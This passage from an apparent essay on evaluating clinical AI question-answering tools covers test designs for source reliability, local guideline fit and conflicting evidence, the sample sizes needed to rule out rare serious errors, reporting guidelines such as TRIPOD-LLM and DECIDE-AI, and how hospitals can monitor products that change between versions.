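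Checking every answer against a second source is a sensible way to protect patients during a study, and it should show roughly how often the two disagree. But it removes the most important situation, in which a busy clinician reads one answer and acts on it. If patients do well, nobody will be able to tell which source was responsible. Neither trial is designed to measure whether patients recover faster or suffer less harm.

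### Is it fair to ask for outcome trials?

Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on NOHARM, thinks of OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials. He told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects such materials to change what happens to patients.

There is a good argument for checking only that a system's answers are right and that doctors understand them. Doctors already use textbooks that have never been tested in randomised trials. If trials have shown that a drug works at a certain dose, a tool that reports the dose accurately shouldn't need another trial to show the same thing. Outcome trials are also slow and expensive, and a hospital that waited for a trial of every new version would never use a current one. By the time *Nature Medicine* accepted the Penda trial in June 2026, the version of GPT-4o it tested was more than a year old, and other researchers were already testing GPT-5.5.

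Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that researchers don't yet have enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will make patients do better. This doesn't really contradict Rodman, who is describing what people should expect from a reference work rather than what anyone can claim. They would disagree about a company that sold its product as a way to improve care but called it a reference work when asked for evidence.

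The comparison with a textbook also has limits. A textbook gives every reader the same text, checked by an editor, whereas these systems write a new answer to each question, often recommending what to do for one patient. More than half of the queries in the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence were about clinical decisions. Rodman himself asks a general model for second opinions, and anyone who does that hopes the answer will change their decision if it was wrong.

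Accurate answers could also have effects that no accuracy test would detect. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, told Spichak that following every recommendation for every patient would be crazy "and a huge waste of resources". Even if each suggested test is defensible, thousands of clinicians ordering slightly more tests could cost a lot and lead to unnecessary treatment. Researchers would have to study what clinicians order in practice to find out whether this happens.

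It therefore seems reasonable to ask for different evidence depending on how clinicians use a tool and what its maker claims. A tool for looking up doses should need only accurate answers and a study showing that clinicians read them correctly. A tool that recommends treatment should also have to improve clinicians' decisions in a randomised trial that includes some wrong advice. A company or hospital needs an outcome trial only if it claims that patients do better, and the Penda trial suggests planning for tens of thousands of patients.

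## What should an evaluation show, and how could it be designed?

A company that sells a dose-lookup tool needs less evidence than one that promises healthier patients, but both must show that their tools' answers are sound. A single accuracy score can't show this, because most of the six utility criteria concern how an answer depends on its sources, the patient or the location. Researchers can test for this by changing one of the three, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

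### One test for each criterion

| Criterion | Questions | What researchers vary | Who judges | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | Treatment questions on topics with a retracted study | Whether the study is in the collection, and whether its title carries a warning | Software for the citations, a clinician for the advice | Answers that rely on the study, and false warnings about sound papers |
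| Guidance | "Should I...?" questions from practice | Patient details, such as kidney function | A pharmacist who sees only the patient's details and the prescription | Prescriptions that are complete and safe |
| Fit to the setting | Questions from several countries | The country or hospital in the question | Clinicians who work there | Answers that change when they should, and answers that rightly stay the same |
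| Sufficient rationale | Questions that one source answers clearly | A detail in that source | Two readers working separately | Whether the answer follows the source, and how many statements the sources support |
| Conflicting evidence | Questions with several small trials | Whether a better trial or a flawed one joins them | Specialists in appraising evidence | Whether only the better trial reverses the answer |
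| Uncertainty | Questions with no relevant studies, each paired with an answerable one | Whether evidence exists | A librarian for the search, a clinician for the answer | Gaps recognised, and answerable questions answered |

For the tests of sources, rationale and conflicting evidence, researchers need a document collection they can edit, so the company has to provide a test copy of its system.

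Testing a system on the same retracted paper with and without a warning in its title helps to identify why it fails. Three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title, were accidentally included in Thelwall's comparison set of valid papers. Given the full text, three language models identified these papers as retracted in eight of nine attempts, although they had missed most of the retracted papers without such a label. A system that fails only on the unlabelled version probably needs better records rather than a better model.

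The evaluation includes sound papers to detect systems that warn about everything, because clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every reference. The models Thelwall tested rarely labelled a valid paper as retracted. But when he asked them to look for clear errors in the research methods, they reported errors in most of the papers, and one model did so for nearly all of them.

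The best test of guidance is probably to have someone use the answer. A doctor reads it for up to three minutes and writes a prescription, which a pharmacist checks against the patient's details. Each case comes in two versions. For example, a woman with a urinary infection has healthy kidneys in one version and failing kidneys in the other, so nitrofurantoin suits only the first. Other doctors use their usual reference work for the same cases, and the researchers time both groups. Time is easy to record, but only six of the 79 studies that Kell and colleagues reviewed in 2024 measured how long users took to find an answer.

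Researchers can test whether a system draws on the sources it cites by editing one of them. Suppose they change the recommended length of treatment from three days to five in the test copy of a guideline on urinary infections. If the system still recommends three days and cites the edited passage, its advice came from somewhere else. The edit has to be medically plausible, because a system should reject an implausible one, such as a fifty-day course. Researchers still need to measure citation support.

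To test how a system handles conflicting evidence, researchers could write reports of trials of an invented drug, so that the system can't rely on memory. They start with three trials of 60 patients each, all favouring the drug. They then add a well-run trial of 3,000 patients that finds no benefit, and the system's answer should reverse. In a second version, the added trial is just as large and also finds no benefit, but it lost half its patients before the end. That may justify more doubt about the drug, but not a confident reversal. Specialists have to agree on both conclusions before anyone runs the system.

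A more natural version of this test uses real changes in medical advice. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used a language model to compare the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. They generated 630 patient scenarios from the differences. Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence to the new advice by 4.6 percentage points, but the models did much better when the researchers gave them the updated guidance directly.

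Systematic reviews that found no eligible studies are a good source of questions for the test of uncertainty. A librarian should repeat each search first, because somebody may have published a trial since the review. If the test has 100 of these questions and 100 answerable ones, a system that always replied "there is no evidence" would get only the first set right, and one that always gave advice could get only the second set right. Both would then score 50% overall, so researchers have to report the results for each set separately.

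### Adapting to the setting: a worked example

Suppose researchers collect 200 questions from clinicians outside the United States. The local guideline agrees with the American one on 160 of them and differs on 40. A system that always gives the American answer scores

accuracy = 160 / 200 = 80%

adaptation = 0 / 40 = 0%.

The 80% looks respectable, but it comes entirely from questions where the place makes no difference.

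A second system gives the local answer to 30 of the 40 questions, but it also wrongly changes its answer on 20 of the other 160. Its accuracy is (30 + 140) / 200, or 85%, which is only five points higher than the first system's, even though the first system never adapts and the second does so on 75% of the 40 questions. A hospital abroad would probably prefer the second system, but it should review those 20 errors first.

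With only 40 questions, a score of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%, so researchers should seek out more questions on which guidelines differ. Bergamaschi and colleagues did this by comparing the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, which gave them 731 scenarios with a separate answer key for each edition. Web search improved the models' results on the international guidance by 4.2 points.

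All of those scenarios involve a difference, so the set can't measure how often a model changes an answer that should stay the same. The "International" edition combines American, British, European, Oceanian and other guidelines, so a system could follow it well and still give poor advice for a clinic in Kenya.

A test also needs questions from several countries, because a system that does well in one may not do well in another. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek and Qwen models at naming the right guideline for most regions, but not for mainland China. No model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international body.

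### How many answers would rule out rare harm?

A test may find no serious errors simply because it is too small. If a system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of its answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

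*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* uses 620 real questions. If physicians had checked one answer to each and found no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 3 / 620, or 0.48%. Physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues. At one million a day, there could be as many as about 4,800 answers with serious errors daily at that limit.

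This is an illustration, not a measured rate, because Feng's graders compared answers and did not count serious errors.

Ruling out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 answers without a serious error, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. A system that passed the larger test could still make up to 100 serious errors a day if it answered a million questions daily. If graders find one serious error in 620 answers instead of none, the upper limit on the true rate rises from 0.48% to nearly 0.8%. Graders can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, finding none in 620 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

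Many published tests are far smaller. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five public chatbots on 61 questions. It detected no overall difference in safety, but every chatbot produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content. Even if a chatbot had made no serious errors on the 61 questions, its true rate of serious errors could still have been about 5%.

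Researchers can learn more from the same number of answers by concentrating on risky questions, such as doses for children. Suppose these make up 5% of what clinicians ask but half of a 600-answer test. Graders find serious errors in six of the 300 risky answers (2%) and one of the 300 others (0.33%). To estimate the rate in practice, the researchers weight each figure by its share of real questions:

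0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.33% ≈ 0.42%.

The raw figure, seven errors in 600 answers, is 1.2%, nearly three times as high.

### Whose questions, and who marks the answers?

To weight results like this, researchers need to know what clinicians ask in practice. Company logs are the largest source of these questions. Feng and colleagues sampled from more than seven million questions that physicians sent to OpenEvidence in one week. But a log contains only the questions that clinicians thought the product could handle.

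Researchers could get a fairer sample of questions by asking clinicians between patients what they want to know, before they choose a tool. This costs more, and some clinicians may word their questions more carefully for an observer. However they collect the questions, researchers should keep the abbreviations, missing details and follow-up questions that occur in practice. They should also ask each question several times on different days, since the quality of a system's answers may vary.

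Specialists are best placed to judge accuracy, and Feng's team recruited graders by contacting physicians from each specialty in proportion to its share of the questions. People like those who sent the questions are better placed to judge usefulness. Both groups need time to look things up, and Feng's graders had very little.

Graders agree more when the task is narrow. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts nearly always agreed on whether a reference matched a particular passage, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. They agreed fairly well on whether a passage was relevant (0.76) and whether an answer covered an essential statement (0.74), but much less on whether a statement was true (0.51). Asking graders to check specific points therefore seems better than asking for an overall verdict on accuracy. Graders also need a way to report dangers that those points don't cover.

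The experts who write the answer key will sometimes disagree. They should write their answers separately, with sources, before seeing any system's answers, and then discuss their differences. If three of five specialists would prescribe one drug and two would prescribe another, scoring by majority vote would mark a reasonable choice as an error. Graders should instead accept both drugs and give extra credit for telling the clinician that practice varies. Researchers can reserve "serious error" for advice that nearly all the specialists consider harmful.

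An existing reference work is a much cheaper answer key. Bergamaschi and colleagues used BMJ Best Practice to generate and mark 3,200 scenarios on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications, plus others on regional differences and updated advice. But where evidence is scarce, the reference work gives expert opinion, so an answer that differs from it may still be sound. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios, answered them and marked the answers. The researchers calibrated the marking against physicians' ratings on 200 scenarios, which helps, but another team should repeat the work with other companies' models.

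The score should also reflect how serious each error is. Bergamaschi and colleagues graded each plan as acceptable (4 points) or as a minor, moderate or major deviation (3, 2 or 1 points). Averaging these points can obscure dangerous errors. If one system gives 90 answers with minor deviations, and another gives 60 acceptable answers and 30 with major deviations, both average 3 points, but the second is more dangerous. The second would also score higher on the researchers' headline measure, the share of acceptable answers (67% versus 0%). Hospitals need to see how many answers fell into each grade, which the researchers also report for their main benchmark.

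Major deviations from a reference work aren't always harmful, so a separate harm score would be useful. Bergamaschi and colleagues mention the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors, which scores potential harm when the patient's outcome is unknown.

### Setting the rules before seeing the results

Comparing four products in pairs on six criteria gives 36 comparisons. Even if all four were equally good, about two of these comparisons would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A company could then advertise any that favoured its product.

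Preregistration, or publishing the study plan before collecting any data, makes it harder to change the methods to suit the results. The plan should name the main measure, define a serious error, and state how many answers will be collected and the grounds for excluding any. In the bacterial vaginosis study, the researchers settled their methods before scoring the replies but didn't register a protocol, so readers can't check that the methods came first.

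The company has to give researchers access, but it shouldn't choose the questions, recruit the graders or approve the results. An independent group could buy ordinary accounts where the terms allow it, and collect every product's answers on the same days. Companies should see the results before publication and be able to reply, but not block publication. A group of hospitals could share the cost, which seems more realistic than each hospital running its own study.

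### From answers to patients

No single study can cover everything from search results to patients' health. The table lists six stages of evidence and the claim that a good result at each stage supports.

| Stage | What researchers do | What they can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Check the search, the choice of passages and the citations separately | Each part works on questions like these |
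| Blinded answer ratings | Have suitable clinicians grade answers without knowing which system wrote them | The answers are accurate and usable as text |
| Simulated decisions | Give clinicians written cases with or without the system, and include some wrong advice | Clinicians decide better on written cases and catch many of the errors |
| Supervised use | Let a few clinicians use the system with patients while someone checks the advice | The system fits into the work, with no obvious safety problem |
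| Randomised trial | Assign clinicians or clinics by chance to work with or without the system | The system improves the care or outcomes that the trial measured |
| Monitoring | Keep testing answers and collecting reports of errors | The product still performs as it did in the earlier studies |

Component tests are useful mainly for finding the cause of a problem. A grader who saw only the final answers in Kim's study couldn't have told whether the search had missed a useful passage or the model had failed to use it.

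Bergamaschi and colleagues also ran a simulated study with nine primary care physicians and 200 written scenarios. AI recommendations raised the share of acceptable plans from 50.5% to 70.0%, mostly because the physicians left out less. This is evidence that the recommendations brought these physicians' plans closer to BMJ Best Practice, but not that patients would benefit, since better plans did not clearly reduce treatment failure in the Penda trial.

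Teams often skip the supervised-use stage of evaluation. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares this stage to the early phases of drug testing, in which researchers look for safety problems before a large trial. It treats a comparison group as optional, because a small study can't settle whether the system works better than ordinary care. The aim is to learn how clinicians use the system, when they override it and what goes wrong, so that researchers don't later spend a year on a trial of a system that clinicians don't use.

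Even products that do not need a randomised trial need monitoring, because the company may since have replaced the version that was tested.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers should state in a paper so that readers can judge the study. Three such guidelines apply to different kinds of research on question answering systems.

The broadest reporting guideline is TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). Researchers have to report the model's version and last training date, and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test data. Readers can use those dates to judge whether the model might have seen the questions in training. Researchers should also describe the graders' qualifications and how well the graders agreed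 with each other. But the items on protocols and registration apply only to studies in healthcare settings, so a team that compares answers outside those settings can follow TRIPOD-LLM fully without mentioning a protocol or registration.

The CHART guideline, presented in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), is for studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and assess its replies. Huo, Collins and colleagues began with a review of 137 such studies, fewer than 40% of which reported basic details such as the date of the queries. Under CHART, researchers should publish their prompts and all the chatbot's replies, and give the date and city of each query. They should also define the reference standard, explain the sample size, state whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading, and report any potentially harmful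 replies. CHART doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers early use with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it report errors and malfunctions, how often clinicians disagreed with the system or changed their minds because of it, how easy it was to use, and any changes to the software during the study. A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers full trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers the skills users need and the analysis of errors.

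TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and DECIDE-AI have large gaps when judged against the six utility criteria. None has an item on whether the cited sources are trustworthy, whether they support the answer, how the system handles conflicting studies, or how a written answer should express uncertainty about the evidence. All three partly cover guidance and setting, through items on the intended use and the place of the study, but researchers can report that their queries came from Nairobi without checking whether the advice suited that setting.

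Vasey and colleagues considered items on interpretability, which is close to the criterion for rationale, and on users' trust, but left both out because researchers had no generally accepted way to measure them. That was reasonable in 2022, but researchers can now measure at least citation support well enough to report it. A team that follows CHART could define its reference standard in terms of the six criteria without waiting for a new checklist.

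A complete report can still describe a badly designed study, and many reports aren't complete. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI systems for this eye disease against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies met 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. Some of the studies were published before the guideline, so these figures don't reliably measure its influence, but they show that researchers weren't reporting much of the AI-specific information on their own.

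### When models change faster than trials finish

A randomised trial can take a year or more, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. This objection to trials is partly fair, because a good result for one version doesn't guarantee that the next will be as good, and a newer model may well have fixed the faults the trial found.

But some things a trial measures change more slowly than the model. Clinicians' habits, their training and the layout of the screen partly determine whether, when busy, they open the references, follow wrong advice or ignore good advice. A better model won't help much if clinicians leave its suggestions out of their plans, as many did in the studies of GPT-5.4 and AI Consult.

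A trial can also allow for updates to the system. The experts who helped to develop DECIDE-AI disagreed about changing a system during a study. They accepted changes in early studies if researchers report each one and its effects, but changes in a comparative trial are much harder to justify unless the protocol provides for them. The protocol could therefore allow a new version only after it passes a fixed set of tests, and require researchers to record which version each clinician used. The trial would then evaluate the product roughly as a hospital would use it, with updates.

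Outside a trial, the amount of retesting can depend on how much the system has changed. Repeating the component tests may be enough after a small update. A new language model or search method calls for new blinded ratings. If the product starts doing something different, such as commenting on notes unprompted, clinicians will use it differently, and the earlier studies of their decisions no longer apply.

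Hospitals can't always tell that a product has changed. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues reported the date instead, June 15, 2026. A hospital could detect changes by running the same 200 private questions every week and having a doctor and a pharmacist read only the answers whose advice has changed. It would need to replace some questions regularly, because medicine changes too. Bergamaschi's 630 scenarios on new advice cover 140 topics that the editors of BMJ Best Practice had revised within about nine months.

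A fixed set of test questions won't catch every problem, so hospitals also have to monitor the system in use. Pharmacists already stop some dangerous prescriptions, and they could record whether the prescriber had consulted an AI system. Such reports will miss many errors. If clinicians at one hospital ask 500 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, they will receive one such answer every two days on average, and the hospital may never notice.

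Checking a random sample of answers would give a better estimate, but few hospitals could review 3,000 answers by themselves. Thirty hospitals could do it together by reviewing 100 each. They should agree beforehand on the error rate at which they would switch the product off.
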